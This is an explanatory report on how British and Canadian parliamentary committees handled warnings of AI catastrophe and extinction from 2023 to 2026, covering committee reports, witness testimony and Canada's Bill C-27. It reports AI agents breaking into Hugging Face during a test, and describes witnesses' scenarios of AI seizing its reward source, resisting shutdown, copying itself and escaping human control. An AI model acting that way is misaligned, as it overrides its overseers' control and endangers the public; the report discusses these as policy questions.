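The committee named twelve challenges in governing AI, with bias first, privacy second and the "existential challenge" last. The order may not be a ranking, but the committee also described the existential challenge cautiously. It wrote that "some people think that AI is a major threat to human life" and that, if this was possible, governance had to protect national security.

This is an odd remedy for the danger Cohen had described. Security agencies mostly deal with hostile states and terrorists, so they are the right people to worry about someone using a chatbot to make a pathogen. But Cohen was talking about a system that takes over its own source of reward without an enemy directing it.

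Members also warned against seeing AI as magic, or as something that creates sentient machines able to improve themselves and make independent decisions. In their view, people instruct a tool and then use its output. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in August 2023, but it fits AI agents much less well, since nobody instructed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to do so. The committee also treated sentience, self-improvement and independent decision-making as a package, though a system can have one without the others. Cohen's argument depends on a system that makes plans, but the system doesn't have to be sentient.

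The report did quote Osborne on AI's abilities. He had told members that AI was very far from human-level intelligence but had repeatedly gone well beyond what people thought possible. Sir Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, had said that even people close to the field were surprised by what large models could do.

The committee's most urgent request was a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws. Members feared that without one, other jurisdictions would set the standards, even if British rules might have worked better. They also wanted the international summit planned for that autumn to discuss all twelve challenges.

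### Questions after the Bletchley summit

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused on catastrophic risk from frontier models, with some discussion of bias and other social harms. The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill.

The next day, the committee questioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official. Clifford's account, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), was more alarming than anything in the interim report's summary. He said OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and he expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in models released in 2024. He added that nobody, including the developers, could predict what these models would be able to do.

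Clifford also had a similar worry to Osborne's about an arms race. OpenAI had no serious rival when it spent six months testing GPT-4 before release. He thought the commercial pressure to release the next model early would be very strong.

The government responded by reaching an agreement with nine companies to let governments test new models for the most extreme risks before release. When Dawn Butler asked about access to the models, Clifford acknowledged that the agreement was not a law and that, in theory, the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

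Clark was more interested in the present. He got Clifford to agree that bias in an AI system was a safety risk, then asked why Britain had done so little about it. The White House was drafting detailed requirements for American agencies that used AI for tasks such as predicting reoffending or screening tenants. Britain had a voluntary standard for reporting on algorithms in the public sector, which by Clark's count had produced six reports in over a year.

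Mian said the government saw no need for a bill because it had no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. Clark replied that it would be a bizarre coincidence if AI had changed so much and not one regulator's powers needed adjusting. He asked whether the Electoral Commission could deal with deepfakes (convincing fake videos or recordings) in the coming elections, and Mian did not have the answer. Tracey Crouch said she found some of what witnesses had told the committee "quite frightening", and that the session was not giving her much confidence.

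Nobody asked about extinction. Stephen Metcalfe, who in January had suggested pulling the plug, came closest with a final question about whether machines might become sentient. Clifford said that if a killer robot kills you, you don't really care whether it is sentient. He added that people knew how to make machines intelligent but not conscious. He said some very intelligent people at the forefront of the field thought AI could reach human level in every domain within the decade, and that Britain needed to prepare for it.

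This was a remarkable thing for the prime minister's representative to tell a committee, and it deserved further questions. But Clifford said it at the end of the hearing, when he had a Eurostar to catch, and no member followed it up.

### A clearer opinion and a weaker demand

The government formally answered the interim report on 16 November, according to the Science and Technology Committee's publication record. It kept its plan for existing regulators to apply five broad principles without a new AI law. In February 2024, it published more detailed plans for regulating AI. It confirmed that it would check for gaps in regulators' powers, as the committee had asked, and announced £10 million to help the regulators.

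With an election approaching, the Science and Technology Committee published its final report on 28 May 2024. The committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient. The report still listed the existential challenge twelfth, but members now gave their own opinion that existential risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored", although policy should concentrate on the here and now.

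Over nine months, the committee came to take the warning slightly more seriously. It had first presented the warning as something that some people thought, and later it would not dismiss the warning itself. By then it had also settled its priorities more firmly, and they did not include existential risk.

The committee weakened its demand for legislation over the same period. In 2023 it wanted a bill in the next session of Parliament, but in 2024 it wanted the next government to be ready to introduce one if existing powers and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. Metcalfe had said in November that he was not sure people still agreed on the need for legislation as much as they had when the inquiry began. A lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had told visiting members that almost all the necessary regulation already existed.

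Two other passages are more relevant to loss of control than the one on existential risk. In one, members said that reports of AISI struggling to get access to companies' future models would be a major concern if true. Clifford had presented this access as a landmark six months earlier, while admitting that companies could withdraw it.

The second passage was about "black box" models, whose reasoning nobody can fully explain. The committee proposed accepting that some models would stay this way and testing their outputs instead. Testing outputs is sensible for a model that reads medical scans, because doctors can check its answers against the patients' eventual diagnoses. It is much less reassuring for the kind of system Cohen had described to the committee, which would behave well in tests until it had a better option.

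A Labour government replied in January 2025, the same month it announced plans for a statutory AISI. Those plans went further than the committee had asked for in 2024, at least as a statement of intent.

### The Lords inquiry and its three-year limit

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee started later and asked a narrower question. At its first session, on 12 September, the chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, said that the inquiry would look at large language models over the next three years (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). That limit did much to determine what the committee would conclude about extinction, because a danger that most witnesses placed five, ten or twenty years away was bound to get little weight.

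Ian Hogarth, whose Frontier AI Taskforce later became AISI, thought AI was underhyped. He said that the computing power available to a given model had grown 100-million-fold in ten years and might grow as much as a million-fold in the next ten. Such growth keeps surprising people because it isn't intuitive. He worried that companies were assessing the safety of their own models, or "marking their own homework". When he had arrived 11 weeks earlier, the department had one researcher with a background in machine learning. The taskforce now had ten people with expertise in frontier AI and £100 million to spend.

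Baroness Harding of Winscombe noticed that Hogarth's advisory board included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, but no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth said he had started with cyberattacks and biological weapons because delay could do the most harm there, and that more appointments would follow.

Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor, worried more about who would own the technology. He saw a serious danger of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Some people in the United States thought backing big technology companies was the only way to keep AI secure. Lawrence said that approach would amount to "autocracy by the back door". He also questioned the attention on Hogarth's £100 million when the public research budget was about £7 billion a year.

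Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said that legislators did not have 12 years to deal with AI, as they had with embryology. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and Parliament passed its embryology law in 1990. The inquiry could have taken her point about timing further.

None of the four witnesses that day warned of extinction, but Stuart Russell did a week later. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that some of his distinguished colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port said Russell had smiled throughout and "frightened the life out of me". Harding soon brought the discussion back to risks that could emerge within one to three years.

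Russell also proposed red lines. If an AI system copied itself, broke into another computer system or advised terrorists on biological weapons, its developer would have to keep it off the market, or recall it if it was already in use. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, plainly crossed the line on breaking into other systems.

Witnesses on 8 November disagreed more about what testing models could achieve than about whether to do it. Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that companies needed to assess risks before release, but that some risks would appear only afterwards. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI, said some models appeared safe but their safeguards broke soon after release. He also feared that if testing became too expensive, only a few companies could afford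 to pass.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November. Stowell suggested that the government had moved from promoting AI to putting safety first. He accepted that the emphasis had shifted, but said safety and innovation were not opposed, because people would not adopt AI they didn't trust. When the Bishop of Leeds asked whether voluntary testing was adequate, Camrose said binding requirements would inevitably come at some point, but that he had no timetable. He did not object in principle to legislation if evidence supported it, but said nobody in the world had that evidence yet for frontier AI.

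Camrose's position was a little circular, because the government wanted evidence before it would compel companies to do anything, but relied on the companies' cooperation to collect it. He did say that if a company refused to follow safety advice and no existing rule covered the case, the refusal would be a reason to regulate quickly.

### How the Lords committee defined catastrophe

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The committee borrowed a scale from the government's National Risk Register, which sorts emergencies by deaths, casualties and cost. A "minor" event on this scale kills up to eight people and a "catastrophic" one more than 1,000. The committee put existential risk in a separate category, beyond the end of the scale.

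| Risk from language models | Scale of harm | Likelihood, as judged in February 2024 | Main request to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term security risks, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | Minor to moderate, up to 200 deaths | The most immediate security risks over three years | Expand existing protections quickly |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in damage | Not likely within three years, but possible | Publish the routes to catastrophe and its warning signs; make safety tests mandatory for high-risk, high-impact models |
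| Existential risk | A global threat to human life | Almost certainly not within three years; highly likely not within ten | Keep watch, without being distracted |

The committee thought a catastrophe could happen in several ways. A model might help someone release a biological or chemical weapon. It might fail suddenly while running part of the water or electricity supply. Or agents might move around the internet semi-autonomously, breaking into systems and improving themselves.

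Committee members described existential risk as AI gradually taking over important political, economic or military functions until people lost control. This could happen because people deferred to systems they no longer understood, or because a system pursued goals that conflicted with human welfare. These are close to what the House of Lords Library later called passive and active loss of control. The committee had therefore understood the warning, but it didn't expect it to come true soon.

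The committee's two main reasons were that systems capable of such a thing did not exist and that experts disagreed about whether they ever would. It cited Russell's point about planning and Blunsom's doubts. In some surveys, people in the industry put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%. A policy director at Microsoft expected AI safety to mature in the coming years. Blunsom and the Microsoft witness both worked for companies selling AI. That doesn't make them wrong, but the committee had cautioned that some organisations might have an interest in emphasising or downplaying risk.

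The executive summary was more dismissive of existential risk than the chapter it summarised. In the summary, members called concerns about the risk "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. In the chapter, they called the threat "highly disputed", put its likelihood above zero, and accepted that the government had a duty to monitor every possibility. Someone who read only the summary would think the committee had settled a question that the chapter left open. The committee mostly repeated what stakeholders had told it about whether talk of extinction distracts anyone.

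"Highly likely" not to happen within a decade is also a weaker assurance than it sounds, because it still allows for a risk that few people would take with their own lives, let alone everyone else's.

### Two ways of setting the warning aside

The Commons committee made no forecast beyond saying that existential risk might not be immediate. Its reports dealt mainly with powers and institutions, and it treated extinction as one of many uncertainties. The Lords committee tried to be more exact by stating how many deaths it meant and over what period, which makes its claim much easier to check.

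It was also more critical of the government, saying ministers had turned too far towards "high-stakes AI safety" and neglected commercial opportunities. But it also called relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms naive, and asked for compulsory tests. These positions are compatible, because a legal duty to test, once it exists, can take up much less of a minister's attention than a summit.

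The Lords committee's treatment of catastrophic risk is hard to reconcile with its treatment of extinction. The government's chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean, had confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs for a catastrophe. Members concluded that this gap needed immediate attention, even though a catastrophe was unlikely. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to extinction, which would be far worse and which nobody could learn from afterwards. Cohen had reasoned the same way when he told MPs that governments should prepare for the early end of the range.

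The committee could reply that the same measures would guard against both. A system able to kill everyone would presumably be able to kill 1,000 people first, so tests for catastrophic abilities should catch it. This reasoning holds if the tests are reliable and the law requires them, but neither committee got such a law.

The committee's three-year forecasts run until February 2027. By early December 2026, no language model had caused a disaster in Britain on the scale the committee called catastrophic, so its forecast about catastrophe has held up so far. Its description of AI's abilities is out of date. Members cited research suggesting that agents able to carry out sophisticated break-ins with little supervision did not yet exist, but less than two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The harm was small, but the committee had treated such agents as a possible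 route to catastrophe.

The ten-year forecast about existential risk runs until 2034. It may well prove right, but one of the reasons for it, the claim that AI can't plan far ahead, is weaker now.

The committee also hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better and developers became more responsible. In Parliament, concern grew instead. Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024 (House of Lords, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024), and Vallance, by then a Labour peer and minister, replied for the government. Lord Strasburger praised the committee's work but said he was deeply worried by the "breakneck pace" of development and the lack of meaningful regulation almost everywhere outside the European Union.

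## Did warnings of catastrophe change Canada's first AI bill?

Judging by the dates, the warnings probably did not change the bill. Canada's government announced rules for general-purpose AI before the main witnesses who warned of catastrophe had testified, and the bill died before any of their further requests could become law. Unlike Cohen and Osborne in London, however, these witnesses had a bill that they could ask members to amend.

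### A bill built around uses

François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the bill was about privacy. Its third part, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have regulated companies that offered or ran AI systems in trade between provinces or countries.

Most of the duties in AIDA applied only to "high-impact" systems. A company with such a system would have to assess and reduce its risks, keep records, publish a description and report harm. But the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright pointed out that the bill did not define "high-impact", which the government planned to do later by regulation. AIDA defined harm as an individual's physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss.

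Neither regulating high-impact uses nor defining harm as harm to an individual suits a frontier model. Lawmakers can list high-impact uses, such as screening job applicants, but a model like GPT-4 can screen applicants, write malware or plan a holiday, and its developer can't know in advance what people will ask for. It was unclear whether the developer would have any duties before someone put the model to a listed use. Extinction does count as harm to individuals, but nobody drafting a law with extinction in mind would define harm that way.

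Champagne told the House of Commons industry committee on 26 September 2023 that he was considering amendments. He sent an overview on 3 October and the full text on 28 November, in a letter published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), his department. He now listed seven classes of high-impact use:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about who gets a service, and at what price
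- biometric identification
- moderation of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

The cabinet could add to the list without a new act. Champagne also proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems, meaning those designed for use in many fields, including ones their developers had not thought of. Before releasing such a system, a developer would have to assess foreseeable harms, test its safeguards, allow for human oversight and have an outside party check that it had complied.

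This settled whether AIDA covered frontier models. But a new section, 5.1, made the duties apply only once a system was on the market or in commercial use, so companies would not have to show compliance during research and development.

### Harris on weapons and power-seeking

Jérémie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, testified a week later, on 5 December. His AI safety company worked with researchers at the leading labs and with American national security officials. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 101* (2023), he told members that safety researchers at these labs talked about near-future AI as a weapon of mass destruction. He expected AI to be able to carry out catastrophic cyberattacks and help design biological weapons within a few years.

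He also warned that AI approaching superhuman ability might become uncontrollable and seek power, for instance by preventing people from shutting it off. He mentioned published studies but relied heavily on what unnamed researchers had told him, so members had much less to examine than they did with Cohen's argument about rewards.

Harris was more persuasive about timing. He expected AIDA to come into force in 2026, when companies would be using hundreds or thousands of times as much computing power to build their models. A law written for the AI of 2023 would already be out of date when it took effect.

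He therefore asked members to ban the development of models above a set level of computing power until developers could prove that the models lacked certain dangerous abilities. He also wanted rules against publishing dangerous models for anyone to download. He wanted developers to be responsible for safety during research as well, because a spy could steal a model, or its makers could lose control of it, before it went on sale.

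Bernard Généreux, a Conservative, said he felt as if he were in a film where a committee learns that the third world war is coming. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, thought of a horror film, but he also asked how people could regulate something more intelligent than themselves. Harris replied that he was not proposing a blanket ban. His limit, in effect a moratorium on the largest models, would hold until a scientific theory could predict dangerous abilities.

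Turnbull then asked whether computing power was a good guide to risk. Harris called it the best single indicator available and said regulators should set the threshold, since any number in the act would soon be out of date. Jean-François Gagné, an entrepreneur who had founded Element AI, objected that developers could make a model perform as if it were ten times bigger by using more computing power when it answered questions. A rule that counts only the power used in training would miss this gain.

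Brad Vis, another Conservative, wanted to hear about the benefits, such as better cancer treatment, and asked whether AI would matter more than the printing press. Harris said it clearly would. He added that people at the leading labs typically expected human-level AI in two to five years.

Ed Fast, also a Conservative, asked whether the committee should go ahead with the bill if it adopted the minister's amendments. Gagné said no, but Harris said yes, because the bill was "significantly better than nothing", and he praised the new rules for general-purpose systems.

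ITBusiness.ca's *AI systems with WMD power will be here soon* began with weapons and mentioned power-seeking by AI only near the end. Weapons are easier to explain than power-seeking, and MPs already knew what a weapon of mass destruction was.

### Tessari L'Allié on control

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, made the argument about loss of control more directly before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2024) on 29 January. He told members that a system smarter than humans could, by definition, out-compete them, so nobody could stop it if it began to treat people as a threat. He also quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction.

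Who wins a conflict isn't settled by definition, because it also depends on what each side starts with. That is why Cohen listed the ability to beat a weaker opponent as an assumption.

Tessari L'Allié said many experts expected human-level AI in as little as two to five years. Engineers at leading labs had told his group there was a 5% to 10% chance that someone would build it in 2024. Nobody did, which was the likely outcome under that forecast.

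His group had already filed a 22-page brief proposing four tiers of risk (AIGS Canada, *AIGS submits comprehensive Bill C-27 recommendations*). At the hearing he welcomed the minister's amendments and asked for more. He wanted the list of high-impact uses to include dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to improve itself or copy itself onto other people's computers. This would improve the bill if the worry is loss of control, because no company sells a system for the purpose of escaping, so a list of uses would miss that risk. He also wanted the law to cover research, open-source models, government and the military.

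At the same session, Todd Bailey of the Canadian industry group Scale AI called AI "just math that makes predictions based on data" and told members not to legislate out of fear. Rick Perkins, a Conservative, said he struggled to reconcile this with the claim that AI could end humanity within two to five years. Tessari L'Allié had given that timescale for human-level AI, not for the end of humanity, but nobody corrected Perkins. Bailey thought experts agreed that any world-ending risk was 20 or 30 years away, which left time to regulate. Tessari L'Allié answered that computing power, data and investment were all growing exponentially, and reminded members how suddenly COVID had gone from nothing to something.

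Jean-Denis Garon, of the Bloc Québécois, was more interested in jobs. He pointed out that people feared being replaced in every technological revolution and then adapted over 30 or 40 years. Tessari L'Allié said that until now there had always been something humans could do that machines couldn't. Garon also asked whether the act should include an automatic review, and Tessari L'Allié said it should.

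Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, gave the warning some support from outside the safety organisations. She said large models posed a potentially catastrophic risk and that she didn't think this was "just fear talking". She proposed a compulsory register of large models and wanted Parliament to pass AIDA as soon as possible.

### Bengio on the pace of progress

Yoshua Bengio was the most eminent of these witnesses and probably the least dramatic. On 5 February he told members that he and many colleagues had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he now thought superhuman AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 108* (2024) records him calling the early end of that range "extremely worrying", but he did not mention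 extinction. When Turnbull asked what Canadians risked without a law, Bengio first named disinformation, then cyberattacks that could come a year or two later, then help with developing weapons.

He wanted some provisions to apply immediately, because under the government's approach enforcement would not begin for about two years. He wanted developers to register their most powerful systems and report on safety. He suggested starting with the American threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and letting a regulator adjust it. He also wanted the high-impact classes to include national security risks and threats to society, such as systems able to copy themselves against their instructions. Developers would also have to demonstrate that a system was safe before they finished training it.

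Perkins asked whether the rules for general-purpose systems went too far. He mentioned a company in his constituency that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. Bengio said general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous, and that stricter rules for them would encourage companies to build specialised ones. The shellfish system should fall outside the definition of general-purpose, which requires a system to be designed for many fields.

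Perkins also disliked passing an imperfect bill, since Parliament might not return to the subject for five or ten years. Bengio thought an imperfect law that regulators could adapt was better than a long delay.

Garon asked how he could be sure that it was really Bengio on the screen. Généreux asked whether the bill would stop criminals. Bengio said the bill could make Canadian companies protect their systems from theft, but criminals could still use systems built elsewhere, so Canada also needed treaties.

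Vis said he was thinking of his one-year-old daughter, and wondered whether legislators were fooling themselves by thinking they could do anything. Bengio admitted no known method could guarantee safety, but said it would be foolish not to try. No member asked him how people might lose control of AI.

### Witnesses who wanted a different bill

Other witnesses thought AIDA neglected harms AI was already causing. Erica Ifill, a journalist who testified alongside Harris, described hiring systems biased against women and police software that sent more officers to already overpoliced neighbourhoods. She wanted AIDA to be a separate bill, and complained that the government had held no public consultation before drafting it.

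Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, said the bill's definition of harm missed damage to groups and to democracy. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring system may never be able to prove that bias was the reason, though the bias may be obvious across all the applicants. Catherine Régis, of the Université de Montréal, asked for human rights impact assessments and a more independent regulator. Both testified alongside Bengio and did not contradict him. Cofone's amendment would have helped with Bengio's concern too, since a threat to society is also hard to describe as harm to an individual.

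Businesses mostly wanted narrower and clearer rules. The AI company Cohere called the new definition of a general-purpose system overly broad. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a much more precise set of high-impact cases and worried that the rules would differ from those of Canada's trading partners. Gagné preferred separate rules for each industry and warned that companies would invest elsewhere if the law was vague.

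Ana Brandusescu, a researcher on AI governance, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that the innovation department could not be trusted both to promote AI and to regulate it. On 14 February 2024, in testimony republished by openparliament.ca, another witness said the department was funding AI projects for champions of AIDA such as Bengio. Such funding is a reason to look carefully at what a recipient says about the department's bill, but it does little to explain why Bengio wanted the bill to be stricter.

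By then Jim Balsillie, a former BlackBerry executive, and others wanted the government to start again. The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations* reported that the Assembly of First Nations and civil society groups also objected to the lack of consultation. Champagne called the bill a "work in progress".

The witnesses with the most extreme fears were thus among those most willing to accept the bill. They thought that time was short and that starting again would use up more of it.

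### Can any change be linked to the warnings?

Champagne had announced the duties for general-purpose systems by early October 2023. Harris, Tessari L'Allié and Bengio all testified after he had sent the committee the full text, so their testimony can't have caused those duties. Most of their more specific requests were missing from that text.

| Request | Minister's text of 28 November 2023 |
|---|---|
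| Harris: no development above a computing threshold without proof of safety | No threshold; an outside check before release |
| Harris, Tessari L'Allié and Bengio: duties during development | Duties begin when a system is on the market or in commercial use |
| Tessari L'Allié: a list of dangerous capabilities | A list of uses, which the cabinet could extend |
| Bengio: a national security class | Not among the seven classes |
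| Bengio and Hadfield: a register of the most powerful models | Developers keep their own records |

The second row matters most for loss of control. OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and a law that applies only to products on the market is poorly suited to preventing such accidents.

Champagne's letter gives other reasons for the changes. Stakeholders had told the government that general-purpose systems posed risks to society as a whole, and the letter gives the example of convincing fake content that could spread disinformation. It also mentions the European Union's AI law and discussions among the G7 countries. ChatGPT had made the gap in the original bill obvious even to people who had never worried about superintelligence.

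The warnings could have reached the minister privately. Turnbull said, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, that the bill came from recommendations by the minister's AI advisory council. Bengio co-chaired that council, and another member told the industry committee that it had discussed Bill C-27. The council is a more plausible route for Bengio's influence than a hearing in February 2024. But Ifill had complained that there were no public records of the council's discussions, so outsiders can't tell whether Bengio used it to influence the bill.

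### The end of the bill

In December 2023, Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party had already listed the bill's remaining stages in both Houses and asked what could be done if the process dragged on. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor who wanted the bill passed, suggested that officials start planning a regulator in the meantime. She noted that Parliament was changing competition law at "lightning speed".

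The industry committee had plenty of other work. The meeting at which Tessari L'Allié testified had officially begun on 11 January with an argument over mobile phone bills, and had then been suspended for 18 days. After Bengio spoke, members applauded him and resumed their discussion of phone bills. They were still examining Bill C-27 clause by clause in May 2024, according to openparliament.ca.

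On 6 January 2025 the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced that he would resign, and the governor general ended the parliamentary session at his request. Bill C-27, still in committee, died when the session ended. Its fate had depended on privacy rules, the committee's timetable and the government's troubles, not on whether Bengio was right.

A witness who testifies on a bill may get a sentence into law, an opportunity no select committee at Westminster can offer, but very little is left of the testimony if the bill dies. The Canadian committee never reported on Bill C-27, so there is no collective judgment of what Harris, Tessari L'Allié and Bengio told it, and the government had nothing to answer. The British committees, by contrast, recorded their views on the extinction warning, and ministers had to reply. When Tessari L'Allié returned to Parliament in 2026, a member asked what had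 become of his recommendations from two years before. According to openparliament.ca, he said there had been "some baby steps", such as the creation of a Canadian AI Safety Institute.

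## What have Canadian committees heard about superintelligence since 2025?

Canadian committees have heard repeatedly since late 2025 that superintelligence could kill everyone. Few members dismissed the warning, but many doubted that Canada could do much about it, and others preferred to talk about chatbots and children. In June 2026 a Senate committee recorded the warning in an interim report and left superintelligence for a later stage of its study.

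After Bill C-27 died, there was no AI bill to amend, so witnesses mostly asked the government to change its foreign policy.

### What the witnesses wanted

In September 2025 the House of Commons ethics committee, which also deals with privacy, agreed to study AI and how Canada should regulate it. On 1 December it heard from Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture and an adviser to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025), he makes three recommendations. Canada should:

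- publicly recognise superintelligence as a national and global security threat that poses a risk of human extinction
- begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit its development, and to restrict and monitor precursors such as recursive self-improvement
- prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil

Leahy defined superintelligence as AI that is better than all humans at all relevant mental tasks and can act beyond human control. This definition assumes that AI that outperforms people would have to be uncontrollable, which his critics dispute. That question is harder than whether to ban AI that no one can control, since almost nobody would object to such a ban.

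His colleague Gabriel Alfour talked about the precursors to superintelligence, the things a developer would need to build it. Many have other uses. Data centres help the economy, for example, and armed forces want AI that can hack. Alfour thought every country should stop its own superintelligence projects because they endangered the country itself. But he wanted countries to restrict dual-use precursors together, so that no country gave up their benefits alone.

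By mid-April 2026, other witnesses had made overlapping requests to the ethics committee and two Senate committees.

| Date | Committee | Witness | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Commons ethics | Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, AI Governance and Safety Canada | Make AI a cabinet priority; lead talks on a treaty; prepare the country for disruption; hold national hearings |
| 26 January | Commons ethics | Steven Adler, former OpenAI safety researcher | Verifiable international agreements; independent auditors; agreed measures of readiness to control AI |
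| 26 January | Commons ethics | Andrea Miotti, ControlAI | Recognise the threat; form a coalition of countries to prepare a prohibition; ban development at home |
| 26 January | Commons ethics | Etienne Brisson, Human Line Project | Study products before launch; educate users; fund research on psychological harm |
| 2 February | Commons ethics | David Krueger, Université de Montréal | Negotiate a treaty at once; slow or pause AI development worldwide |
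| 2 February | Commons ethics | Anthony Aguirre, Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and the public wants it; support specialised AI tools |
| 2 February | Commons ethics | Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | Require proof of safety before sale, as for medicines |
| 26 February | Senate social affairs | Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | More research on keeping control; thorough testing of chatbots |
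| 15 April | Senate transport and communications | Connor Leahy, by then at ControlAI | Recognise the threat; negotiate a prohibition; monitor developments and plan for scenarios |
| 15 April | Senate transport and communications | Emily Laidlaw, University of Calgary | Comprehensive digital laws, with "no-go zones" for AI |

Tessari L'Allié had changed his emphasis since 2024, when he wanted Bill C-27 to cover dangerous capabilities. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026), he now said that his organisation was not openly calling for much new regulation. He argued that AI was hard to monitor and would be far more powerful by the time a law took effect. He preferred simple measures such as banning deepfakes, giving existing regulators more resources, and having a treaty ready for when the United States and China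 realised they needed one.

Krueger took the strongest position. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he said that he initiated the 2023 extinction statement and that superintelligence is about five years away if nobody acts. He thought existing tests could show that a system was dangerous but not that it was safe. When Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked how countries could verify an agreement, Krueger told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2026) that the most robust method was to stop making advanced AI chips and stop maintaining the factories that produce them.

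Tegmark, on the same panel, said he was "not talking about a pause on AI at all". He wanted Canada to treat AI products like medicines, which companies can't sell before completing clinical trials. In April, Leahy told senators that he didn't want to slow data centre construction, because the companies would take their work to China or rogue states. The three men gave no agreed advice on whether a government should close chip factories or allow more data centres.

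Tegmark thought requiring approval before sale would also protect Canadians from loss of control, since nobody could guarantee that a superintelligent product wouldn't overthrow the government. But this requirement, like the duties in Bill C-27, would not cover accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in five months later.

His historical example was also very inaccurate. He said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused more than 100,000 babies in North America to be born without arms or legs, and that the American regulator was created as a result. The usual estimate is more than 10,000 affected babies worldwide. The regulator already existed and had refused to approve the drug, which supports his argument better than the version he gave.

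### Members who accepted the warning

Thériault accepted the argument most completely. In January he suggested to Tessari L'Allié that defending Canada against ever more powerful AI was a losing strategy, and that somebody would eventually have to stop its development. He also cited a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, which Leahy had quoted in December, that people understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work. Given that, he asked why the focus shouldn't be on negotiating a global ban. Tessari L'Allié agreed that a global agreement could become a ban, or at least provide a break.

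In February, Thériault asked what the committee could do to get negotiations started. Aguirre suggested that Canada take a public position against building superintelligence. Krueger told members to repeat what they had heard to anyone who could help bring about a treaty.

Outside the hearings, AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists support from four Conservative MPs, seven senators, and a Bloc MP who signed on behalf of all the party's MPs.

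Not everyone who agreed understood the subject. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, told the ethics committee in January that superintelligence already existed and was "taking over as we speak". Nobody corrected him, and Brisson, whose project helps people harmed by chatbots, replied that superintelligence could already train itself and make decisions that people didn't understand.

Brisson later told Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, that all experts agreed on the biggest risks, but in December the lawyer Carole Piovesan had told members that leading researchers were divided. She said Bengio and Hinton warned of an existential threat, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, saw AI more as a way to augment human intelligence.

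Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, found Leahy and Alfour's comments "very disturbing", but was confident of success if everyone sat down with good intentions. In February she noted that the committee had heard about these dangers from only one woman, and asked whether women researchers saw things differently. Krueger blamed the shortage of women in AI and named several who shared his concern, including Ajeya Cotra, who later investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Naming women who agreed with him did not fully answer her question.

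The senators were more openly alarmed. In the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026), Dawn Arnold called Leahy's testimony "somewhat panic-inducing" and the chair, Larry Smith, said he needed a blood pressure pill. Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law, said Leahy was terrifying her too.

She told the senators that the usual approach to regulation, which makes companies assess and reduce their risks, assumes that society can tolerate some errors. She said this isn't true of every risk, so she wanted the law to ban some kinds of AI. She cited the threats Leahy had described as a reason but did not say exactly what she would ban.

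### Requests for evidence

Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked Tessari L'Allié which "evidence-based risks" justified urgent federal action, and how Canada could avoid making policy out of fear. Tessari L'Allié conceded that present harms, such as AI-powered scams and cyberattacks, did not by themselves justify involving the whole government, but said they mattered as early signs of where AI was heading. Barrett had asked for evidence, but Tessari L'Allié relied on forecasts for this larger claim. He cited company heads, other experts and engineers who had left the leading labs, who thought smarter-than-human AI was possible in two to five years.

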